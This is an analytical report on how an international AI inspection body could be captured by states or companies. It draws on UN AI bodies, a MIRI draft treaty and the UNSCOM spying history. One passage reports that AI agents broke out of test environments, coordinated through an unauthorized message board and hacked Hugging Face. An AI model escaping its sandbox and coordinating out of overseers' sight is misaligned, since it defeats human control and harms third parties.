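# Institutional safeguards against capture of an international AI body

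## How an international AI body could be captured, and who fears it

An international AI body is an organization of several states that assesses the risks of artificial intelligence, inspects the sites where companies develop it, or reports on whether states and companies keep agreed rules. Bodies that assess AI already exist, but inspection bodies have only been proposed. In 2026, more than twenty governments, the UN Secretary-General and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic all asked for steps toward creating them. Inspectors would need to closely examine the most valuable technology of a few firms in two countries, and other governments would act on their reports. Control over such a body would be very valuable, and a state that expects a rival to gain it has a good reason not to join.

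Designers of international organizations guard against capture in several ways. They mix nationalities on inspection teams, limit what inspectors may tell their home governments, protect trade secrets, require large majorities for sensitive votes, set fixed terms for directors, bar conflicts of interest and let states contest findings. How useful each safeguard is for an AI body depends on what capture means and who fears it. Frontier states and non-frontier states have different fears. The frontier states are the United States and China, where companies develop the most capable models, and the non-frontier states are all the others, from Germany to Barbados.

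### Existing bodies and proposals

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, one of which is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026, Guterres announced in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* that its 40 members, experts from different regions and disciplines, had taken up their appointments. The panel reviews research but has no right to enter laboratories or data centres. In June 2026 it warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, whether through human misuse or by acting on its own, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), published by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe.

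The panel has no inspectors, but its publications can still embarrass a company. In September 2026 it published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments two months earlier, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, describes that account. A government or company that wanted such an account softened would already have a reason to pressure the panel's members.

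The other UN body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting open to all member states. It met for two days in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, and the next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the presence of every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also pulls its conclusions towards the lowest common denominator. Governments also discuss AI in smaller groups, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD and a series of summits hosted in turn by the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India.

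China promotes its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely seat. Li presented it as a place to cooperate and spread AI to poorer countries, and his proposal did not include inspection. The US and China, the two frontier states, also have a direct channel. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that after a summit in September the US government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a line for reporting AI incidents.

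The oldest and least specific of the proposals is an "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, suggested that a similar authority should inspect systems and require audits once an AI project passes a certain level of capability or computing power. The phrase has since been used for many different designs, and some people use it without having a design in mind.

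*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement article by article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. The agreement would create an executive council and, below it, a technical body to coordinate restrictions and verification. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and move all sizeable collections of AI chips into monitored facilities.

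Governments have so far asked for less. In September 2026 a group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to look into founding an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states once AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes "enable verification" as verifying compliance, which is a stronger role than the original describes, since an institution can enable verification by lending methods to national agencies without employing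 inspectors.

Guterres went a little further at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, calling on states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, help for countries that lack capacity, and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, wanted states to develop the framework within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. He left it to the states to decide who would do the evaluating and whether evaluators could enter a company's premises against its will.

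| Body | Status in December 2026 | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | At work | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | One session held, the next in May 2027 | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China has promoted it since July 2025 | None in the original proposal |
| US–China dialogue and incident line | US government announced it in September 2026 | None announced |
| "IAEA for AI" | An idea with many versions | Yes, in the OpenAI founders' version |
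| MIRI draft agreement | Model treaty by researchers | Yes, with continuous access to chips at first |
| Institution in the September 2026 call | Signatories want UN members to "explore" it | Open |
| Guterres's framework | A call for talks | Open |

The proposals with real inspection powers come from researchers and people in the industry, and no government has yet endorsed one. There is still time, then, to debate safeguards before anyone settles on a design. Because no government has backed such a proposal, most of what states say about capture concerns global AI governance in general, and one has to infer how they would feel about inspectors.

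### What capture means

A body is captured when one state, bloc, company or donor controls or steadily influences it in a way that turns its work away from its mandate. The term comes from the study of national regulators. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to acquire the regulation they live under and have it run for their benefit. International bodies have the same problem, and the parties they inspect are also their members, voters and funders.

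Influence alone is not capture, since member states are expected to argue for their interests in open meetings and will sometimes win. A body can also be weak without being captured. The Global Dialogue cannot compel anybody, but its founders never gave it that job, so its weakness does not mean that anyone has diverted it from its purpose.

Vetoes are harder to classify as capture. If a treaty lets either of two states block any finding, and one blocks a true finding about itself, that state has acted lawfully, but the body has failed to report a violation, as it was supposed to do. Scher and colleagues defend the concentration of power in their council as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities". A government outside the council could fairly answer that the drafters have written capture into the treaty. Both descriptions fit, so it helps to judge a safeguard by what happens to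 a true and unwelcome finding rather than by whether anyone broke a rule.

Influence reaches a body by four routes.

Staffing is the most obvious route to capture. Governments lend employees to international organizations and usually keep paying them, an arrangement called secondment. An inspector whose ministry decides their next posting in effect works for both the ministry and the organization. An AI body would face a further difficulty, because most people who can tell a training run from ordinary use work, or recently worked, for the companies it would inspect.

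A state can distort an international AI body's findings by choosing what to tell it, for instance by passing on intelligence about a rival's data centre and keeping quiet about an ally's. It can also take home what inspectors see. This may leave every finding correct and still turn the inspectorate into an intelligence service for one of its members.

An international AI body can be captured through more than its votes. An outside interest can also influence the agenda, the choice of director-general, whether a draft needs more technical review and the wording of the summary. Delaying a decision is often enough to serve that interest.

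Large contributors seldom have to threaten an international AI body to influence it, because the secretariat knows how much it depends on their money and tries to anticipate what they want. Contributions in kind can also give donors influence. A body that tests AI models needs computing power and access to the models, and both would have to come from a handful of firms, at least at the start.

Companies can use all four routes, and some are asking for the body. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems for frontier AI. Even if their motives are good, a common standard has to start from somebody's existing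 methods, and the firm whose methods become the standard has had a say in what counts as a violation.

### One inspection, four routes

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, as the MIRI draft agreement does, and a new inspectorate has to enforce it. A company in one frontier state, the host, runs a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. The company declares that the site only serves existing models to customers. Each chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in theory and perhaps half that in practice, so a training run there could reach the limit in a little over two days.

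The rival frontier state tips off the inspectorate that the site's power use looks like training, but doesn't mention similar signs at an ally's data centre. The secretariat sends six inspectors. Two are seconded from the rival state and paid by its defence ministry. A third used to work for the company and hopes to go back. The two seconded inspectors spend a long time on the cooling and the network layout, which help explain how the company trains so cheaply but have little to do with the declaration. They describe both back home that weekend. The former employee accepts the company's usage logs without asking for the raw data behind them.

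Even so, the team finds traces of a large training run and drafts a finding that the declaration was false. The host's ambassador gets enough allies on the executive council to send the draft back for technical review. During the five-month review, the host, which pays a quarter of the budget, mentions to the director-general that its parliament is scrutinizing next year's contribution. The secretariat closes the file as inconclusive.

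Apart from the two inspectors who talked, it is hard to name anyone here who clearly broke a rule. Each frontier state also captured something, since the rival got the secrets and the host got a clean record. Countries without a seat on the council paid their share of the costs and received only one word of information. Their complaint would be quite different from the host's or the rival's, and a safeguard that addressed one complaint might do nothing for the others.

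### The six fears

Frontier states have three reasons to distrust an international AI body, and non-frontier states have three of their own.

1. Secrets will leak to rivals.
2. Hostile majorities will rule against the frontier states.
3. A rival will cheat, and nobody will detect it.
4. The strong will exclude everyone else from decisions.
5. Inspectors will visit the weak and exempt the strong.
6. The strong will block findings, or buy them.

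Governments have often stated the second and fourth fears openly. The evidence for the others comes more from governments' situations and from what designers of agreements expect governments to demand.

### What the frontier states say

The US government has opposed global governance of AI for more than a year. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over these efforts. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these complaints and the administration's alternative, which is to have other countries adopt American technology and, with it, American standards. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser,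 told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026, adding that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

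The events of 2026 changed the tone of the UN debate much more than they changed this position. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of 194 speakers raised AI in the General Assembly of September 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier. President Trump, one of the 128, rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The heads of two American companies were then on their way to the same building to ask for oversight, a contrast drawn in the headline of Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

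US opposition combines two objections. One is that the wrong people would run the body, such as foreign bureaucrats, unfriendly majorities or the Chinese Communist Party. This is mainly fear 2, but also partly fear 6, since the Action Plan describes a rival buying influence. Safeguards can in principle help with this objection. The other objection is that AI should not face burdensome rules from anyone. Voting thresholds and conflict-of-interest policies can't address that, because even a perfectly neutral inspectorate would still enforce rules. The largest uncertainty about whether safeguards matter at all is probably how much of US opposition comes from distrust of who would run the body and how much from dislike of regulation.

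The US government's dealings with China suggest that distrust plays some part. While rejecting global governance, it agreed to the bilateral dialogue and the incident line, where no majority of other states can outvote it. In November 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again, in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account included a line about keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). So the American position at the end of 2026 leaves some room for rules, if the United States makes them with one other party and keeps a veto.

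China's public position is friendlier to the UN. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, which Guterres recalled with approval in Shanghai (*Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, 2026). At the Security Council in September 2026, China called for shared global governance while the United States rejected international controls (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) wrote that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" had set him apart from other leaders, even Xi.

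Being "not opposed" to oversight does not mean that China would open its data centres to inspectors, and its general statements commit it to very little on inspection of its own companies. China did not sign the September call, whose third request was for an institution to provide such oversight. The UN framework suits China fairly well, because it has a veto in the Security Council and can hope for support in the General Assembly from developing countries that have benefited from its investment. This is an inference from China's interests, but it would explain why hostile majorities come up in American complaints about the UN and hardly at all in Chinese ones.

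Fears 1 and 3 come out most clearly in the MIRI draft agreement, because drafting it meant imagining what both governments would demand. The agreement's listed drawbacks include that it "risks leaking sensitive information due to verification" and that it gives up the American technological lead. Leaks are a risk because, until engineers have built tamper-resistant mechanisms into the chips, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the hardware, in the same rooms where companies run their most advanced models. Kratsios attacked control and bureaucracy in his speeches and did not dwell on leaks. But a government that will not let an international body set standards is unlikely to give that body's staff physical access to the servers.

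To guard against cheating, Scher and colleagues design their whole agreement for a "low-trust environment". They give special weight to the separate efforts of the United States and China to check on each other, so that neither has to rely on the technical body alone. They do this because they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused on its own. A state that cheated for half a year could therefore erase the other side's lead or build one of its own. Detecting the cheating only after a five-month review, as in the invented case above, would be almost useless. By the same estimate, an agreement between the two countries alone would fail in a couple of years, when the next country caught up. Frontier states therefore have their own reason to want inspectors in everybody else's data centres.

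### What everyone else says

The signatories of the September call are more varied than its Nordic origins suggest. Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed the first version, as did the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. By 25 September the number had reached 26, still without the two frontier states, the United States and China, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a report in the Turkish-language magazine Perspektif. Unlike Washington, the signatory states want an institution, but they worry about what kind the frontier states would accept.

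The fear they voice most is fear 4, exclusion from decisions. Guterres said at a summit in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July 2026 had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. If that is right, more than half of the UN's 193 members had no part in the debate about frontier AI until then. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the same summit that small states often get no chance to give their view on the rules that bind them. The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports that Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, asked in September for small island states to be included in global AI initiatives from the outset. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) paraphrases Guterres as saying, more generally, that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it.

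The MIRI draft agreement would do little to reassure these states. It is designed for as many countries as possible to join but only a few to govern, because an agreement can be changed faster when fewer parties have to consent. That argument has some force given how fast AI develops, but the arrangement is close to what Mottley was objecting to.

Fear 5 has a precedent in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections but exempts the five recognized nuclear powers. In AI, people express this fear more by talking about access than about inspectors. Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants in Bridgetown asked for regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. The leaders who signed the September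 call asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". All of them seem to think that rules made in the name of safety could end up keeping latecomers out.

Under the MIRI draft agreement, this could happen even though the rules apply to everyone. The United States and China would also accept heavy limits. But the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025, which a university or a hospital group could afford. A regional pool like the one the Bridgetown participants asked for would be monitored from the start. Scher and colleagues also expect sanctions against states that hold out, and they rely on the coalition's ability to "sufficiently suppress" AI development elsewhere. The draft makes nobody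 responsible for sanctioning the two states that lead the council, and it is difficult to see who could do it.

The sixth fear is that powerful actors will block or buy the body's findings. Governments rarely accuse one another of this in public before a body exists, but they repeatedly ask for independence. The September signatories want independent evaluation by qualified people with sufficient access. Guterres wants independent and credible oversight. French President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries must build their own capacity to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to the Global Times report. France is a rich country with its own AI companies, so the worry extends beyond poor countries.

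Capture is a concern because a few countries and companies hold most of the world's computing power, AI expertise and investment, as Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). A body that needs all three would have to get them from the states and firms it inspects. In Bridgetown he added that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". If he is right, a non-frontier state has to worry about both states and companies buying influence over the body, and a company is harder to hold to account than an ambassador.

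Mottley's own answer sidesteps the problem. When asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and wanted it as a condition of sale. A state with such a switch could protect itself without anyone else's finding, but it would still need to know when to use it, and Barbados cannot inspect data centres abroad, such as those in Texas.

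### Where the fears pull against each other

Many obvious remedies for one fear make another worse. Deep and frequent inspections would make cheating harder (fear 3), but they would also let more foreigners see more secrets (fear 1). A veto for the frontier states protects them against hostile majorities (fear 2) but lets them block a finding (fear 6). Keeping inspection reports confidential protects companies, but it also hides a report that somebody has paid to soften. Giving small states more seats would reduce their exclusion but enlarge the majority that the US government already distrusts.

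Countries also do not divide neatly by which of the six fears they hold. The Netherlands, home to the firm that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, has secrets that it would not want inspectors to take back to their own countries. The United States suspects China of buying influence in international bodies, and smaller states suspect both of doing so. Each frontier state would probably accept a hostile majority if it ruled only against the other.

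Their interests do align on one point, the inspection of frontier data centres. The United States would want inspectors in Chinese data centres because it fears that China will cheat, and China has the same reason to want them in American ones. Non-frontier states want inspectors in both countries because they fear a system that inspects only weaker states. Starting with the largest data centres in the two frontier states would address both fears 3 and 5. It would also expose the most valuable secrets first, so whether either government would agree depends largely on who the inspectors are and what information they may take away.

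## Multinational inspection teams and who employs the inspectors

A government that lets inspectors into a data centre will want to know where they come from and who pays them. Mixing nationalities on a team is meant to make the inspectors watch one another, so that no single government can slant the report or take secrets unnoticed. However, the inspectors on a mixed team may all be employed by their own governments. The UN inspectorate that searched Iraq for weapons in the 1990s had help from dozens of countries, but American intelligence agencies still used it for their own purposes.

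### Three ways to find inspectors

The simplest arrangement is for states to inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched the trucks that left its gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government trusted its own inspectors, though nobody expected them to be neutral. That trust was enough for a treaty between two parties, but a third country would have had to choose between two partisan accounts.

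A treaty can instead set up a new body with its own staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors, all international civil servants. A treaty can also give the job to an existing body, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the IAEA. An existing body's inspectors can start sooner, but they may lack the right expertise. For example, someone who has spent a career measuring uranium cannot easily tell from network traffic whether a cluster of chips is training a model.

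*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, measures how often states have chosen each arrangement, using a database of arms-control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The study began in a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and appeared in June. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors, meaning the staff of a new or existing body, in 47.4% of their mechanisms (consistent with 18 of 38). Bilateral treaties did so in only 4.9% (consistent with 3 of 61), and in the rest the two states inspected each other.

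Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections. They add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. They conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, modelled on the OPCW, and advise against giving the IAEA the extra work.

The count supports this only partly, because even in multilateral treaties, slightly less than half of the mechanisms use institutional inspectors. Since the count is of mechanisms rather than treaties, a few elaborate treaties could account for much of the total. It also measures how often states chose an arrangement, not whether the inspectors found violations or stayed independent. Finally, the institutional category can include both inspectors whom the body pays and inspectors on loan from governments, a difference that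 mattered a great deal in Iraq.

It is also unclear whether an AI treaty would more closely resemble a bilateral or a multilateral treaty. Two states would own most of what inspectors need to see, but nearly two hundred would want to rely on the inspectors' findings.

### How UNSCOM lost its neutrality

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them, according to a later planning document from the United Nations (2000).

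UNSCOM had practical reasons to use people from government intelligence services. It had access to an American U-2 spy plane, but the UN employed nobody who could interpret the photographs. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who joined UNSCOM in 1991, explained in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that professional photo interpreters work for governments, mostly in intelligence. Other countries sent intelligence staff too. Richard Butler, who became UNSCOM's chairman in 1997, counted 40 or more contributing nations besides the United States, according to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), and one of Russia's inspectors was a senior KGB officer.

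An AI inspectorate would face similar pressure to rely on national governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than on its own, and suggests that states with weak intelligence services could rely on those of stronger states.

UNSCOM's dependence grew in August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and revealed how much the inspectors had missed. The units hiding the weapons turned out to be guarding Saddam as well, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened in to find the weapons would also learn about Saddam's security. Rolf Ekeus, then UNSCOM's chairman, told members of the Security Council about this overlap in early 1997.

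By then the listening had begun. A Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes how it developed. In 1996 Ekeus approved missions on which inspectors carried ordinary commercial scanners and recorders. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to its National Security Agency. It then let only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see the results, and gave them only what it considered relevant to UNSCOM's work.

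On 6 January 1999, the Boston Globe and the Washington Post both reported that the United States had used the UN to spy on Iraq (Lynch 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, in the Globe). American officials at first described the intelligence as a byproduct of the inspections (Lippman and Goshko 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Within two days they had confirmed the radio interception and acknowledged keeping material unrelated to weapons. Officials also told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams (quoted in Solomon, *War and Forgetfulness*).

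They argued in their defence that UNSCOM had asked for the help, that UN resolutions called on states to provide it, and that Iraq was to blame because it used the same units to guard its president and its weapons. One White House aide told TIME that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq."

A second story, in March, was more damaging because it described an operation that UNSCOM had not approved. UNSCOM had wanted to watch its surveillance cameras from Baghdad instead of driving out to collect the tapes, and the United States offered to build the radio relays. According to the Washington Post, the American technicians who installed them in 1996 hid antennas inside to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this operation differed from the one Washington had admitted because UNSCOM did not know about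 the antennas and because they gathered information unrelated to its mandate. The White House would not comment directly on the report. Butler, Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all said they had not known about the operation.

Several other claims were never settled. Ritter, who had resigned in August 1998, believed that American planners used his team's information to choose bombing targets that December. Butler strongly doubted it, because the Pentagon had many other sources. Ritter also wrote that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organized it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the White House denied using intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to change the regime, and that Ritter did not offer proof for all his claims. UNSCOM also could not check whether Washington had passed on everything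 relevant. Its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans once invited them to the National Security Agency to look at the raw material.

The reports of U.S. spying seriously harmed UNSCOM. In *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette 1999), diplomats said the inspections had little chance of surviving. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and the Security Council replaced it that December.

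However, the spying was probably not the main cause of UNSCOM's end. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before any of these articles appeared, and France, Russia and China already wanted to lift sanctions, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. David Kay, a former inspector, blamed Iraqi obstruction. But Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and American officials had now confirmed part of the charge.

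The two operations call for different remedies. UNSCOM's chairman authorized the radio interception, so different employment contracts would hardly have prevented it. The problem was that one member state decoded the recordings and decided what to share. The antennas came in with technicians on loan from a government and equipment that the same government had built. If UNSCOM had employed its own technicians, they might have found the antennas or refused to install them. An AI inspectorate would likewise need its own technicians for any monitoring device it attaches to a rack of chips.

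### UNMOVIC's staffing rules

In early 1999 the Security Council asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim how to restart inspections. The panel's report, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), called for a body with "a clear United Nations identity", more staff on the UN's own payroll and fewer supplied free of charge by governments. The Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) that December. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, submitted a staffing plan in April 2000.

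Under the plan, the UN would employ and pay most of the staff, who would be subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter. Under that article, staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states undertake not to try to influence them. UNMOVIC would recruit for competence and integrity, from the broadest possible geographical base. Specialists needed only occasionally would go on a roster after completing UNMOVIC's own training, and would receive a UN contract each time they joined a team. Experts on a government's payroll could take part only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

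UNSCOM's remaining staff could apply for the new posts but had no right to them. The plan allowed intelligence to flow only from governments to UNMOVIC. Iraqi oil sales funded UNMOVIC, according to its *Basic facts*, so the inspectors' salaries did not depend on contributions from any interested government.

### What the reform cost, and what a contract can do

About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by the time Blix submitted his plan. The new rules caused few of these departures, since there had been no inspections in Iraq for more than a year and people had drifted away. But according to the Washington Institute, some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping seasoned arms-control professionals out of UNMOVIC, and Blix resisted them. Replacing experienced inspectors in the name of neutrality can also help a state that wants inspectors to know less.

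The damage seems to have been temporary. RFE/RL reported that UNMOVIC relied on UNSCOM's archive for its analysis. UNMOVIC also used the almost three years before Iraq readmitted inspectors to study its predecessor's work and build what the Arms Control Association calls "a well-trained cadre of inspectors". An AI inspectorate could not spend so long preparing, because AI capabilities advance every 6 to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate.

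Relying on governments to lend inspectors in a crisis may not give an international body the expertise it needs. The Acronym Institute warned that such teams would have uneven training and no experience of working together, and that suspicions of bias would be hard to avoid. It wanted the Security Council to set up a permanent commission before UNMOVIC's staff dispersed. The Council did not, and Ewen Buchanan, who had worked for both UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, later told The Herald that most of the expertise was gone. So a body that wants skilled inspectors in a crisis has to keep paying them between crises.

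It is harder to show that a UN contract changes anyone's loyalty. Buchanan said that the staff worked for the UN, not for a country or group of countries. But he had been UNMOVIC's spokesman, and he said the same of UNSCOM's chairmen, so his testimony does not show that the contracts were the reason.

There are good reasons to expect UN employment to make inspectors somewhat more independent of their governments. While the contract lasts, an inspector does not depend on a home ministry for salary or promotion. The contract also makes taking a ministry's instructions a breach that the director-general can punish with dismissal, whereas a seconded official may see briefing the home ministry as part of the job.

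An employment contract does little, however, to stop an inspector from secretly working for an intelligence service, and the inspector remains subject to national law. Ritter told Frontline that when he took his suspicions about American activity inside UNSCOM to Duelfer, Duelfer advised him to stop investigating because he could get into trouble with the FBI. The FBI later investigated Ritter over contacts with Israeli intelligence that he said UNSCOM and the US government had approved. Chinese inspectors would be similarly constrained, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to support state intelligence work, with no exception for those who work for the UN.

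UN contracts are still worthwhile, mainly because they stop the routine reporting to home governments that secondment encourages. But a contract is unlikely to make either frontier state trust the other's nationals, and each will want a say in which inspectors it admits.

### Refusing an inspector

Inspected states already have a say in who inspects them in nuclear and chemical inspections. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement of 1972 (INFCIRC/153), the director-general sends a state the name, nationality and qualifications of each proposed inspector, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. It can also object later to an inspector already working there. In either case, the agency must propose somebody else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director-general can refer the matter to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Under the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement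 that many states have added since 1997, an inspector is approved unless the state objects within three months.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state also accepts an inspector by default if it doesn't object within 30 days. It can remove names from the general list at any time with 30 days' notice, but once notified of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone on that team. This restriction is useful because the state must object before it knows who will come and what they will look for. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the director-general can refer the problem to the executive council.

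A state can refuse an inspector without giving a reason. It may have a good one, such as evidence that the person works for a hostile intelligence service, but it can also use this right to exclude the most effective inspectors. In September 2023 the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, including specialists in uranium enrichment. Grossi condemned the decision but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. Such refusals may also influence the remaining inspectors, who can see that they might be barred too if they write a tough report.

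States can also refuse inspectors because of their nationality. Iraq had no right to reject UNSCOM's inspectors, but in the autumn of 1997 it expelled all the Americans among them. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's executive chairman, responded by withdrawing the entire team. This kept Iraq from choosing its inspectors, but inspections stopped until Russia persuaded Iraq to back down.

Letting states refuse inspectors would do more harm in AI than in chemistry because so few people have the necessary skills. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues cites an industry estimate that fewer than 150 people could lead the development of a frontier model with a very large budget. Not every inspector has to be that good, but an inspectorate would be lucky to recruit a few dozen people who could catch a capable company hiding a training run. If a state could reject ten of them without explanation, the rest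 would have little chance of detecting a hidden run there.

### Who inspects under the MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose that when one state requests a short-notice inspection of another it suspects and the executive council agrees, both states must approve the inspectors. This lets the inspected state reject people it suspects of spying and the requesting state reject people sympathetic to the host. Because the host must open the site within 24 hours, the technical body would help states maintain lists of inspectors approved in advance.

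The draft does not specify what happens if a state approves very few inspectors. It sets no deadline for answering, does not treat silence as consent and puts no limit on refusals. A state that approved only three generalists could comply with the 24-hour rule and still be fairly safe from discovery. The draft models its short-notice inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention and could adopt the convention's rules on refusals too.

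The arrangement for permitted training runs is more openly partisan. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations need written approval from inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC", who must be present at the site. Either can withhold approval or demand changes. Sixteen H100 chips can perform that many operations in about a week. A university in Nairobi that wanted to train a medical model at this scale would need an American and a Chinese official to come and sign, and no Kenyan or other inspector would have a vote.

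The United States and China would also provide the auditors who work inside high-risk organizations, and would interview researchers who used to work on banned topics. At sensitive sites, the draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access and uses more automated monitoring. The result is mutual inspection by two states, coordinated by a secretariat. This is nearly the opposite of Article 100, because the inspectors represent their governments.

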